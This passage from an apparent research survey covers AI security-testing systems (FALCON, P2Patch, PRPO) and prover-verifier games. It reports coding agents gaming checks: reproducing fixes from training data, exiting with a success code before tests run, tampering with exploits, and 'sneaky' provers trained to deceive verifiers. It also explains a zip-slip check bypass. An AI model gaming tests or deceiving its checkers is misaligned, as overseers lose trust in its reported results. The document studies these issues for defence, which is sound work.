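|---|---|---|---|---|
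| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| 2–5 | 14.3% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 26.9% |
| 5–10 | 16.8% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 36.1% |
| 10–20 | 16.8% | 31.9% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

The strongest attacker broke twice as many programs with the largest budget as with a single script, and it was still breaking new ones when it reached that budget. A longer attack might well have broken some programs that FALCON reports as secure at its usual budget of 5 to 10 scripts. The weakest model, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, hardly improved with a larger budget, partly because it wrote fewer than 5 scripts on average when asked for 10 to 20.

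These percentages are shares of all 119 programs, whether or not they had a flaw, so they are not true-positive rates. With the largest budget, GPT-5.4 broke 48 programs. Normally about 45 of GPT-5.4's first attempts fail CWEval's tests, including attempts that simply don't work. So some of the 48 were probably false alarms or had flaws that CWEval doesn't test for.

Telling GPT-5.4 which weakness to look for didn't help. With two to five scripts per task, it broke 31 programs when given the correct CWE type and 32 with no hint. A wrong hint reduced the number of broken programs to 20. Le and colleagues therefore leave hints out of FALCON, which makes sense because models often pick the wrong weakness from a feature request.

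### Smaller gains in real projects

SusVibes is a harder test because the agents must add features to existing Python projects. Le and colleagues placed FALCON inside three agent frameworks (SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code), where it attacked each change before accepting it. The same model wrote the code, attacked it and read the undecided traces. The table gives averages over the three frameworks.

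| Coding model | Functional, without FALCON | Functional, with FALCON | Secure, without FALCON | Secure, with FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1% | 46.6% | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 71.0% | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 63.6% | 19.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 82.6% | 20.8% | 24.9% |

FALCON raised security scores for all four models by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points without reducing functionality. That is only six to nine more secure solutions across the 186 tasks in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, and most working solutions remained insecure. The choice of framework mattered more than FALCON did. Without FALCON, GPT-5.4 scored 14.5% for security in Claude Code and 28.5% in OpenCode. Adding FALCON in OpenCode raised the score to 32.8%, GPT-5.4's highest.

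Limited coverage probably explains much of the difference from CWEval. A function in a large project may need a database, a session and several other components before an attack can reach its flaw. SusVibes also covers more than twice as many CWE types as FALCON's detectors do.

FALCON's instructions forbid scripts from depending on the clock, so that each script gives the same result every time. This rule prevents scripts from demonstrating some flaws, such as the Django password flaw, which can be detected only through timing. A script could still demonstrate the expired-session flaw by presenting a cookie with an old creation date.

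The scores are also somewhat unreliable. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, examined how solutions are scored as secure in SusVibes. The benchmark allows each task a number of failed tests, because some tests fail for unrelated reasons. One solution to a task from the imaging library Pillow passed with two of the three allowed failures, although one of the two was the security test that the task was about. Le and colleagues used the same kind of allowance.

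Compagna also confirmed 182 cases of cheating by agents on Endor Labs' leaderboard. In 137 of them, the agent had reproduced the project's real fix from its training data, sometimes including the original comments. After Compagna corrected for cheating and scoring errors, Claude Opus 4.8's security score in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Problems like these should inflate the results with and without FALCON by similar amounts, so they affect the absolute scores more than the difference FALCON makes. They also make any comparison between OpenCode's 28.5% and the leaderboard's top score of 24.0% unreliable.

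Training the coding agent may achieve more than attacking each of its changes. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes an agent trained on security planning, coding and testing, whose security score on SusVibes rose by 11.5 points. Its functional score also rose, by 13.6 points, so part of the security gain may come from more of its code working. FALCON could in principle also check the changes made by an agent trained this way.

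Le and colleagues also list the overhead of running attacks as a limitation of FALCON, along with the need for a working environment, which isn't always available.

### FALCON as a training reward

Over-optimization of a proxy signal should be a bigger danger in training than in repair, because training pushes a model towards the signal over thousands of attempts. Le and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B. The models practised on 655 security-related tasks, writing eight solutions to each. The reward for a solution y was

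r(y) = 0.5 · r_func(y) + 0.5 · r_sec(y)

where r_func is the share of functional tests that the solution passes. Only the security term r_sec varied between the six versions of the experiment. One version used REAL, an existing reward based on a static analyzer. Another used SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code. The remaining four used FALCON or a combination of two rewards.

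FALCON needed two changes for this purpose. Running a new attack on every solution would have taken too much compute, so a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a fixed set of scripts for each task in advance. Le and colleagues also left out the model that reads traces. The security reward was 0 if the crash check or a detector found a violation and 1 otherwise, including when the result was "no evidence". They chose this lenient rule because repeated false alarms would lower the reward for correct code and train the coding model to write overcautious programs that do less.

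The rule creates a loophole, since code that the scripts can't reach earns the full security reward. The functional tests should limit this. If a model renamed the function to avoid the scripts, for example, the functional tests would fail too.

The resulting models then solved 164 held-out tasks. Each score comes from three training runs with different random seeds.

| Security reward | Func-Sec@1, 3B model | Func-Sec@1, 7B model |
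|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

All six versions steadily increased their own training reward. But with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3B model's held-out score eventually fell while its reward kept rising. This is a risk with a static analyzer because a superficial rewrite can remove a warning without fixing the flaw. Learned scores carry a similar risk because the model can pick up whatever style scores well.

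Combining REAL with SecCodePRM did not help. Adding FALCON to either one improved results, and both of these combinations also beat FALCON alone. A plausible explanation is that FALCON withholds the reward from code with flaws its scripts can trigger, however good the code looks, while the other reward still gives some guidance when the scripts find no flaws. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

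These results are strong evidence against relying on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, at least for small models, but weaker evidence about learned rewards in general. For example, FALCON's comparison does not include the reward model that Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained to reason about vulnerabilities and improve security without reducing functionality. The experiment also does not cover large coding agents that work on whole projects.

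Le and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to defeat the fixed scripts without becoming secure against other attacks. The model's gains on tasks and tests not used in training suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. But training ran for only 50 passes over the tasks, and a longer run would give the model more opportunity to specialise. Le and colleagues suggest writing new scripts periodically, or letting the attacker adapt as the coding model improves.

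## P2Patch: attacking each security patch after it passes

FALCON attacks code that an agent has just written. P2Patch, a system from October 2026, applies the same idea to repairs. A coding agent fixes a known vulnerability, then an attacker looks for another way to exploit the same weakness in the fixed program. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the attacker broke a patch that had already stopped the original exploit.

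### A check that compared characters

Human developers also write patches that stop only the attack they know about. One example comes from plexus-utils, a library used throughout the ecosystem of the Java build tool Maven. One of its functions unpacks archives, writing each entry to the path given by its name, such as `docs/readme.txt`, inside a target directory. Until 2016, the function did not check where the path led. It would write an entry named `../escape.txt` one level above the target directory, where it might overwrite an important file. This attack is known as zip slip.

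The 2016 fix added a check, in which `dir` is the target directory and `f` is the file about to be written:

```java
if (!f.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath())) {
    throw new IOException(...);
}
```

If the target is `/tmp/x/target`, the entry `../escape.txt` resolves to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. That path doesn't begin with the target's path, so the function rejects the entry. But `startsWith` only compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends. The entry `../target_EVIL/f` resolves to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same 13 characters as the target, so it passes the check and the function writes the file to a sibling directory outside the target. Anyone who tested the fix by replaying the original exploit would have seen the exploit fail and concluded that the flaw was gone.

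The project replaced the check in November 2025:

```java
if (!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
        && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath)) {
```

The added separator makes the comparison stop at a directory boundary, since `/tmp/x/target/` is not the beginning of `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. The Linux distribution openSUSE keeps a copy of the change, *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025), which lists GitHub's Copilot coding agent as author and a human developer as co-author. It includes a test that tries to write into a sibling directory. The gap received its own number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-67030* (2026).

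Garware (2026) reconstructed a similar case in *Beyond the Patch*, involving PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. The framework could load and run code from a local file without the operator's permission. A fix added a permission check in two places but missed a third. The original exploit failed in version 4.6.31, but the attack still worked through the third place until the developers closed it in version 4.6.32.

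*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes three official patches that failed to stop even the known exploit. It also describes model-written patches for Apache InLong, a data-transfer system, that protected a neighbouring delete operation with the same flaw, although nobody had asked the models to look there. A coding agent can therefore sometimes fix the same flaw in neighbouring code without an attacking agent.

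### Blocking too little or too much

A patch that blocks its exploit can also be wrong because it blocks legitimate use. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example from the programming language PHP in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*. The call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter when it should have returned ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. A model's patch stopped the crash by turning the call into an error. The patch passed PHP's existing tests, none of which covered this case.

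The same researchers collected 209 vulnerabilities whose developers had added a new test along with the fix. They then ran these tests on patches from three repair systems. All of the patches had stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests, but more than 40% failed the developers' new tests. Some of those tests enforce a particular design or convention, so not every failure means a bad patch. But *PatchBench* (2026) found a similar gap with a different benchmark. The three best agents it tested stopped over 97% of the original exploits but solved only about half of the tasks once the scoring also covered normal behaviour.

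P2Patch's repeated attacks address patches that block too little. It relies on the project's existing tests to catch patches that block too much, and in the evaluation two human reviewers also read each patch.

### The loop

The agents begin with a description of the flaw. It gives the weakness type, the relevant places in the code and, where available, the route by which an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation. They receive neither the official fix nor any published exploit, and they have no web access. P2Patch then proceeds as follows. (The paper calls the attacker the "exploiter", the coding agent the "patcher" and an exploit a "proof of vulnerability".)

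1. The attacker turns the description into an exploit that works on the unpatched program. It has three attempts, and if none succeeds, P2Patch abandons the repair.
2. The coding agent changes the program until the exploit fails. It can correct its patch twice.
3. The attacker reads the patch and looks for a different exploit of the same weakness. It may use another input, encoding, entry point or neighbouring path.
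4. If the new exploit works, P2Patch adds it to a permanent list, and the coding agent must block it without letting the first exploit work again. The attacker then tries again, for up to four rounds. The loop ends early if the attacker proposes nothing or its proposal fails.
5. P2Patch replays the other exploits on the list and runs the project's tests.

If the coding agent blocked only Alice's request for invoice 1042, P2Patch's attacker would read the patch and request invoice 1043. If the coding agent then added a proper ownership check, the attacker might look for another endpoint that sends the same files.

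P2Patch is meant to keep every exploit on the list blocked, but its final checks leave a small gap. If an earlier exploit works again in the final replay, P2Patch rejects the patch. But the coding agent may still revise the program after that replay to repair a failed project test. According to the published pseudocode, P2Patch then rechecks only the first exploit, so the revision could allow an exploit that the attacker found later to work again.

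### The parallel with program synthesis

The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, a method for generating programs that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, introduced in 2006. A programmer writes a specification F, which can be a slow but obviously correct program, and a sketch S of a faster one with some constants missing. The task is to find values c for the missing constants such that the two programs agree on every input:

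∃c ∀x: F(x) = S(x, c)

Trying every input for every c would take far too long, so two solvers take turns. The synthesizer finds a c that works for the few inputs collected so far. The verifier then searches all possible inputs for one on which the programs differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the collection and the synthesizer tries again. If none exists, the program is correct. With inputs of m bits there are at most 2ᵐ counterexamples, so the process must end, and in practice it usually ends early. Synthesizing a program that counts the ones in a 16-bit number took 21 rounds, although there are 65,536 possible inputs.

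In P2Patch the coding agent takes the place of the synthesizer, the attacker that of the verifier, and the list of exploits that of the collected inputs. If Eᵣ is the list after r rounds and e is a new exploit that works, then

Eᵣ₊₁ = Eᵣ ∪ {e}

and the next patch should block everything in Eᵣ₊₁.

The parallel with synthesis does not extend to the verifier. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) defines a verifier as something that returns no counterexample if and only if the candidate is correct. P2Patch's attacker is a language model with a limited budget, so it may return nothing because it missed an exploit. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that some versions of synthesis also lack a verifier that can certify correctness. Like P2Patch, they keep the loop but cannot guarantee a correct result.

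P2Patch would not be equivalent to synthesis even with a perfect attacker. Jha and Seshia note that synthesis may never finish when there are infinitely many candidate programs, and there is no fixed limit on the patches a coding agent could write. P2Patch also has no counterpart to F. Nobody has a complete specification of which archive entries plexus-utils should reject, so the attacker has to judge what counts as the same weakness.

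### Three outcomes

A judge program, separate from both agents, determines whether each exploit worked. It runs the exploit in a container and records one of three outcomes. "Reproduced" means the exploit ran and caused the harmful effect. "Blocked" means it ran but did not cause the effect. "Inconclusive" covers everything else, such as a timeout, a failed build or a missing file.

P2Patch gives neither agent credit for an inconclusive run. If inconclusive runs counted as blocked, the coding agent could "repair" the invoice endpoint with a syntax error that stops the server from starting, because Alice would no longer receive Bob's invoice. If they counted as reproduced, the attacking agent could claim a new exploit by submitting a script that always times out.

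Garware uses the same three outcomes but adds a control. Alongside each attack, the test harness performs a permitted action at the same point in the program, and it reports "inconclusive" unless that action succeeds. For the invoice endpoint, Alice's failure to download invoice 1042 would count as a successful defence only if Bob could download it. This catches an endpoint that refuses everybody, which P2Patch would detect only if the project's tests covered it. However, if the control fails for an unrelated reason, the harness also reports a real violation as "inconclusive".

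### Stopping the agents from tampering

Both agents work on the same files, so each can easily cheat. The attacker could delete the ownership check from the invoice endpoint and then report that Alice can read Bob's invoices. The coding agent could edit the exploit so that Alice requests her own invoice, or make the script exit before it reports anything. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a similar shortcut at OpenAI, where a model in training was asked to make all unit tests pass and learned to end the program with a success code before the tests ran.

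P2Patch therefore takes a snapshot before each agent's turn. After the attacker's turn, it undoes any change outside the exploits folder, and after the coding agent's turn, it undoes any change to the protected exploits. Every configuration in the evaluation used these guards, so the results don't show how often the agents would have cheated without them.

The guards can't stop a coding agent from writing product code that recognises one particular exploit, though the attacker's next attempt may expose this. They also can't ensure that a new exploit differs meaningfully from the old ones. P2Patch rejects a candidate that just repeats an earlier command, but otherwise only instructs the attacker to find a distinct exploit. A different encoding of the same attack may therefore count as new.

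However, outright fakes like those in *PoC-Gym* seem unlikely. An exploit that attacked its own copy of the flawed function would keep working no matter how the coding agent changed the product, so the repair would fail. In the main experiment, the coding agent eventually blocked every exploit the attacker added.

### What the attacker found

The benchmark, VulnRepairBench, contains 60 vulnerabilities from Java projects and 41 from C and C++ projects. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, played both roles inside Claude Code.

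Two of the 101 runs ended without a patch because the attacker could not produce a first exploit. In the other 99, the patch blocked the first exploit, and the attacker then searched the patched code for new ones. It found at least one in 41 runs and 68 in total.

| Round | Runs that reached it | Runs with a new exploit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
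| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The rate need not fall as the patches improve, because only runs in which the attacker has just succeeded continue to the next round. The later rounds therefore contain the vulnerabilities that are hardest to repair completely. The last two rates are also based on very few runs. Four runs reached the limit while the attacker was still succeeding, and those patches may well have had further gaps.

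Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper bound on the share of runs with a distinct exploit, because some of the 68 exploits may be variants of each other. The figure could also underestimate the share of patches that were incomplete, since the attacker missed some exploits that were known to work.

### Held-out coverage

The researchers scored the final patches with two sets of held-out exploits that they had written by hand. The first set has 324 exploits that work on the vulnerable program but fail after the official fix. The second set has 66 exploits that still work after the official fix, such as the sibling-directory exploit in plexus-utils, and covers 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities.

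The set of 66 depends more on the researchers' judgement, because no official fix confirms that the behaviour is a flaw. The projects' histories give some support, since developers later closed 14 of the gaps, after a median of just over two years. In 12 of those cases, the change or a linked issue described the same defect. Another nine gaps were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects.

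Coverage is the share of held-out exploits that a patch blocks, averaged over vulnerabilities. A vulnerability scores zero if the system produced no accepted patch for it. In the baseline, single-pass repair, the same coding agent received the same description of the flaw but had no exploit and no attacker.

| Method | Exploits that the official fix blocks | Exploits that the official fix leaves open | Mean cost |
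|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass repair | 78.1% | 42.1% | $0.45 |
| P2Patch | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |

Both gains were statistically significant, but they came from a minority of cases. On exploits that the official fix blocks, P2Patch did better for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for three and equally well for 81. On exploits that the official fix leaves open, it did better for 11, worse for two and equally well for 27. Over the whole benchmark, P2Patch cost about $165 more than single-pass repair. That is roughly $12 for each of the net 14 vulnerabilities where it did better on exploits that the official fix blocks. This is very little for a widely used library, but it adds up for a company with thousands of minor findings.

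The gain on gaps in the official fixes looks larger, with a rise from 40.9% to 71.2%, when the 66 exploits are pooled instead of averaged over vulnerabilities. The pooled result is less informative because ten of the exploits target a single gap in one project, yamcs.

P2Patch improved on single-pass repair for a vulnerability in plexus-utils that let an attacker inject system commands. The single-pass patch blocked four of eight held-out exploits. P2Patch's attacker added one exploit to the list, and the final patch blocked all eight. The sibling directory case, a different vulnerability in the same library, was not a gain because single-pass repair had already blocked it.

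Held-out coverage measures how much a patch blocks, but not whether legitimate use still works. Yu, Shi and colleagues found that existing tests often miss faults that break legitimate use, so the evaluation relies heavily on human review. Two reviewers judged each patch without knowing which system or model had written it. They rejected only one of P2Patch's patches in the main experiment, but far more when a different model wrote them.

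### The first exploit and the loop

P2Patch gives the coding agent a working exploit, then attacks the patch the agent writes. To separate the effects of these two steps, the researchers also ran a version that stopped once the patch blocked the first exploit.

| Version | Exploits that the official fix blocks | Exploits that the official fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass repair | 78.1% | 42.1% |
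| With the first exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With the first exploit and the loop | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The loop accounts for more than half of the gain on exploits that the official fix blocks and three quarters of the gain on those it does not block. It did not lower the score for any vulnerability. The improvement from the first exploit alone was small enough to be due to chance. However, the three vulnerabilities for which P2Patch delivered no patch lowered the result for that step, so the exploit may help more than the table shows when the attacker produces one.

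Most of the improvement came from the first two rounds. Across the 39 vulnerabilities that had gaps in the official fix and were measured at every round limit, coverage of those gaps rose from 45.7% to 55.6% after one round, 59.0% after two and 61.5% after three. The fourth round did not raise coverage further, though the attacker still found four exploits in it, so these were either close variants of earlier ones or outside what the held-out exploits cover.

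The experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of attacking patches from the benefit of extra work. P2Patch cost more than four times as much per vulnerability as single-pass repair, and the experiment didn't test spending that money in other ways, such as asking the coding agent several times to look for sibling paths. FALCON's results suggest that running attacks works better than rereading code, but they concern new code and different models.

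### Other models

Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the full procedure with three other models, each playing both roles.

| Model | Accepted patches, of 101 | Runs with a new exploit | Exploits that the official fix blocks | Exploits that the official fix leaves open | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | 79.5% | $2.43 |
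| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | 60.8% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | 40.0% | $0.16 |

All four attackers often broke patches that had passed. GLM 5.2 wrote the best final patches and also broke its own patches most often, which suggests that better models don't make the attacking step unnecessary. However, the share of runs with a new exploit is hard to interpret by itself, because it rises with a stronger attacker and falls with a stronger coding agent, and here both were the same model.

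GPT-5.6 Luna's low scores come mostly from missing patches. Its accepted patches blocked 90.9% of the exploits that the official fixes block. But human reviewers rejected 26 of its patches that had blocked the exploits and passed the automated tests, all of which a team without human review would have accepted.

The researchers ran single-pass repair only with Claude Haiku 4.5, so the table doesn't show how much the loop improved the other models.

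### Earlier repair systems

San2Patch, LoopRepair and PatchAgent also use language models to repair vulnerabilities in repeated attempts, but their target stays the same between attempts. LoopRepair, for example, checks each candidate patch against one crashing input. Iranmanesh and colleagues ran all three systems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored them with the held-out exploits, on the C and C++ vulnerabilities that each shares with VulnRepairBench. Each cell gives the earlier system's score, then P2Patch's score on the same vulnerabilities.

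| System | Exploits that the official fix blocks | Exploits that the official fix leaves open | Mean cost of the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| San2Patch | 60.8% / 92.2% | 10.0% / 60.0% | $0.48 |
| LoopRepair | 32.5% / 93.0% | 18.2% / 63.6% | $0.38 |
| PatchAgent | 83.6% / 92.9% | 16.7% / 66.7% | $0.32 |

LoopRepair delivered patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. All 30 stopped the crashing input, but only 10 stopped every held-out exploit that the official fix stops.

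P2Patch's lead over San2Patch and LoopRepair on exploits that the official fix blocks probably comes more from the general coding agent than from the attack loop. On the full set of C and C++ vulnerabilities, single-pass repair in Claude Code with no exploit scored 85.7%, and P2Patch scored 91.3%. The loop matters more for gaps in the official fixes, where single-pass repair reached 25.0% and P2Patch 58.3%, though only 12 of the C and C++ vulnerabilities have such gaps.

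### Where P2Patch did worse

P2Patch scored lower than single-pass repair on three vulnerabilities. One was a zip-slip flaw in hutool, a Java utility library. The single-pass patch blocked four of the five exploits that the official fix blocks, and P2Patch's patch blocked one. P2Patch's coding agent had a working exploit for one path and repaired that path, whereas the single-pass agent worked from the description of the flaw and covered more of the code. The attacker then found no working exploit, although four of the held-out exploits still worked, so the loop never widened the repair.

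A narrow counterexample would matter less in synthesis. Jha and Seshia proved that choosing the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't change which problems the method can solve, because the verifier keeps returning counterexamples until the program is correct. P2Patch has no such protection against an unhelpful first exploit. As with hutool, the attacker found no new exploit in DependencyCheck, a tool that scans software for vulnerable components, even though four of the six held-out exploits that the official fix blocks still worked against the patch.

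In the other two cases P2Patch delivered no accepted patch. For a flaw in the image library libtiff, the attacker's exploit never triggered the bug. For one in the workflow tool Apache DolphinScheduler, the human reviewers rejected the patch. In both projects, single-pass repair had blocked all the exploits that the official fix blocks. Using those patches as a fallback would have raised P2Patch's coverage from 84.7% to about 86.7%, but for libtiff that would have meant accepting a repair that P2Patch could not test with a working exploit.

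## Training attackers and reviewers against each other: the PRPO experiment

Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), a method that Amazon researchers presented in October 2026, trains an attacker and a reviewer against each other. The attacker learns to put exploitable flaws into working code, and the reviewer learns to catch them by reading the code. Le and colleagues had suggested letting FALCON's attacker adapt in a similar way. The agents in P2Patch, by contrast, don't learn from one repair to the next.

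In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) discard the attacker after training and keep the reviewer. They report that a small reviewer trained this way judged 64.8% of patches correctly in applications not used in its training, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than a much larger model without this training, but was still far from reliable.

### Prover-verifier games

PRPO has the same basic structure as an older line of research, although Pahwa and colleagues don't cite it. Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak but trusted verifier can learn the truth from a powerful prover that it can't trust. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this into a game between two neural networks. ("Verifier" here means only the model that judges the prover's claims.)

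The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for being right. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier says "yes", even if that is wrong, so the prover is helpful when the correct answer is "yes" and deceptive when it is "no". A good outcome is both complete, meaning some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

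In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether a small plus sign in an image had a particular colour, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send it the coordinates of the plus sign. When the true answer was "no", the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

Whether such a protocol emerges depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first and the verifier then adapts. The verifier can use any pattern that distinguishes the prover's true claims from its false ones to reject the false ones, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. But if the verifier first commits to the rule "accept only if I see the right plus sign at these coordinates", the prover's best response is to send the real coordinates whenever they exist.

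Anil and colleagues analysed eight orders of play. They proved that a stable outcome is guaranteed to be complete and sound only if the verifier commits before the prover and before the question is revealed. A verifier that already knew the question could settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. If both sides commit at the same time, a good protocol is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message.

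A verifier can reach high accuracy during training just by learning to recognise some habit of its opponent, without checking anything. To test for this, the researchers froze each finished verifier and trained the prover further against it. Every "yes" from the verifier that had trained with a self-interested prover was still correct, while every "yes" from one that had trained with a purely helpful prover was wrong.

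OpenAI researchers later applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. One prover wrote correct solutions in its "helpful" role and convincing but wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. In each round, the researchers first trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it.

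Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided the tax by dividing the prover's job between a fixed solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. This system solved 56.9% of problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary way. The models were small and from 2023 and 2024, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note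 that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

In the earlier experiments, Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier only if its solution was correct or incorrect, as its role required. Training went worse with this reward, which has much the same form as the one PRPO's attacker receives. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

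All these experiments also needed questions with known answers. PRPO gets its answers by building the code and attacking it.

### What the attacker has to deliver

Each training round starts with a real application, a feature request and a change that already implements the feature correctly. PRPO also assigns a place in the code and a label, which is "vulnerable" 70% of the time and "clean" otherwise. For a vulnerable patch, it names a weakness class too. (The paper calls the attacker "Red", the reviewer "Blue" and the judge the "verifier".)

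For the invoice endpoint, the correct change would include the ownership check. If the label is "vulnerable", the attacker must edit the change so that Alice can download Bob's invoice while everything else still works. If the label is "clean", the attacker must make an edit of similar size that introduces no weakness.

The judge then runs five checks in an isolated container:

1. The patch applies to the project.
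2. The application builds.
3. The existing tests pass.
4. The requested feature works.
5. A prepared exploit succeeds if the label is "vulnerable", and none succeeds if the label is "clean".

These five checks form the execution gate, F, which is 1 if the patch passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't write the exploit. Pahwa and colleagues reason that a model that wrote its own exploit would learn to write one that always reports success, much as some agents in *PoC-Gym* did without any training.

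The researchers prepared 60 places, covering seven weakness classes, in Grimoire, a bookmark manager written in TypeScript. A place qualified only if an exploit worked on a weakened version of the code and failed on the original. Before the contest, they trained the attacker on public examples of vulnerabilities and on its own successful patches, which brought the share of patches that passed the gate to 70%.

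Running the exploit gave a different label from a static analyzer on 54 of 600 sampled patches. The analyzer flagged 35 of the 191 patches that no exploit could trigger and missed 19 of the 409 that an exploit could. If the analyzer had decided the reward, the attacker could have earned it for the 35 patches that only looked vulnerable.

### The attacker's reward

Four reviewers read each patch, and each states how confident it is in its verdict. If cᵢ is the confidence that reviewer i places in the correct label, then

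q = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4

and the attacker's reward is

R = F · (1 − q)

As an invented example, suppose an attacker removes the ownership check from the invoice endpoint, the patch passes the gate, and the reviewers put the probability that it is vulnerable at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is q = 0.6, so the attacker earns 1 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.4. If the patch had broken one of the application's tests, F would be 0 and the attacker would earn nothing, whatever the reviewers' estimates.

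The same formula applies to clean patches, except that q is the reviewers' average confidence that the patch is clean. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward when the reviewers wrongly suspect a clean patch. This encourages harmless patches that look dangerous, which machine-learning researchers call hard negatives. A reviewer that flagged every change near an access check would do badly on them.

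Hard negatives may also reduce the problem of separate styles, because the same attacker writes both kinds of patch from the same starting point and loses reward whenever one of its habits reveals the label. The PRPO attacker is always rewarded for making the reviewers wrong, whereas the helpful prover in the OpenAI game was rewarded when the verifier recognised its solutions as correct.

### The reviewer's objective

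The reviewer aims for high balanced accuracy, the average of its true-positive rate (TPR) and the share of clean patches that it clears. With FPR for the false-positive rate, that is

balanced accuracy = ½ · (TPR + 1 − FPR)

A reviewer that flags everything scores 50%, as does one that clears everything.

Simpler scoring would have been easy to game. In a related experiment, Pahwa and colleagues had two models play 36 rounds without changing their weights. The reviewer received two points for catching a flaw and one for clearing a clean patch, and it finished with 34. It would have scored 40 by rejecting every patch, because 20 of the 36 were vulnerable. The model didn't do this, but training would have pushed it toward rejecting everything.

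PRPO therefore gives more weight to the rarer label. The reward of a reviewer that places confidence c in the correct label is

R = (1/π) · (s(c) − λ · FP), with s(c) = ½ · (1 − (1 − c)²)

Here π is the frequency of the label, 0.7 for vulnerable patches and 0.3 for clean ones. FP is 1 if the reviewer flags a clean patch and 0 otherwise. λ is a small penalty that PRPO adjusts during training to keep the false-positive rate at or below 10%. With a confidence of 0.8, s(c) is 0.48, so the reviewer's reward is 0.69 for a vulnerable patch and 1.60 for a clean one.

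### Four attackers, four reviewers

PRPO trains four attackers and four reviewers together. All eight share one frozen base model, and each has its own set of additional weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. The two sides take turns learning, with one side held fixed while the other trains.

Every 50 rounds, PRPO removes the weakest member of each group. It judges members by their results and by how much their behaviour differs from the others'. It replaces each removed member with a slightly altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors. A full run lasts 1,000 rounds, and only the best reviewer goes on to the final tests.

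The group also helps to assign credit. The first attacker's reward of 0.4 might reflect a good patch or an easy task, so PRPO gives two attackers the same task and the same four reviewers, then compares their rewards. Suppose the reviewers give the second attacker's patch confidences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Then q is 0.3 and its reward is 0.7. The first attacker's advantage is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and the second's is +0.3, so training discourages the first patch and encourages the second. If PRPO had instead compared both rewards with an average of 0.3 over many different tasks, it would have encouraged both patches.

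This comparison has a cost, because the other attacker's reward also contains some luck. Write an attacker's reward as R₁ = d + e₁, where d depends on the task and the reviewers and e₁ is everything particular to that attempt. The difference between two attackers is

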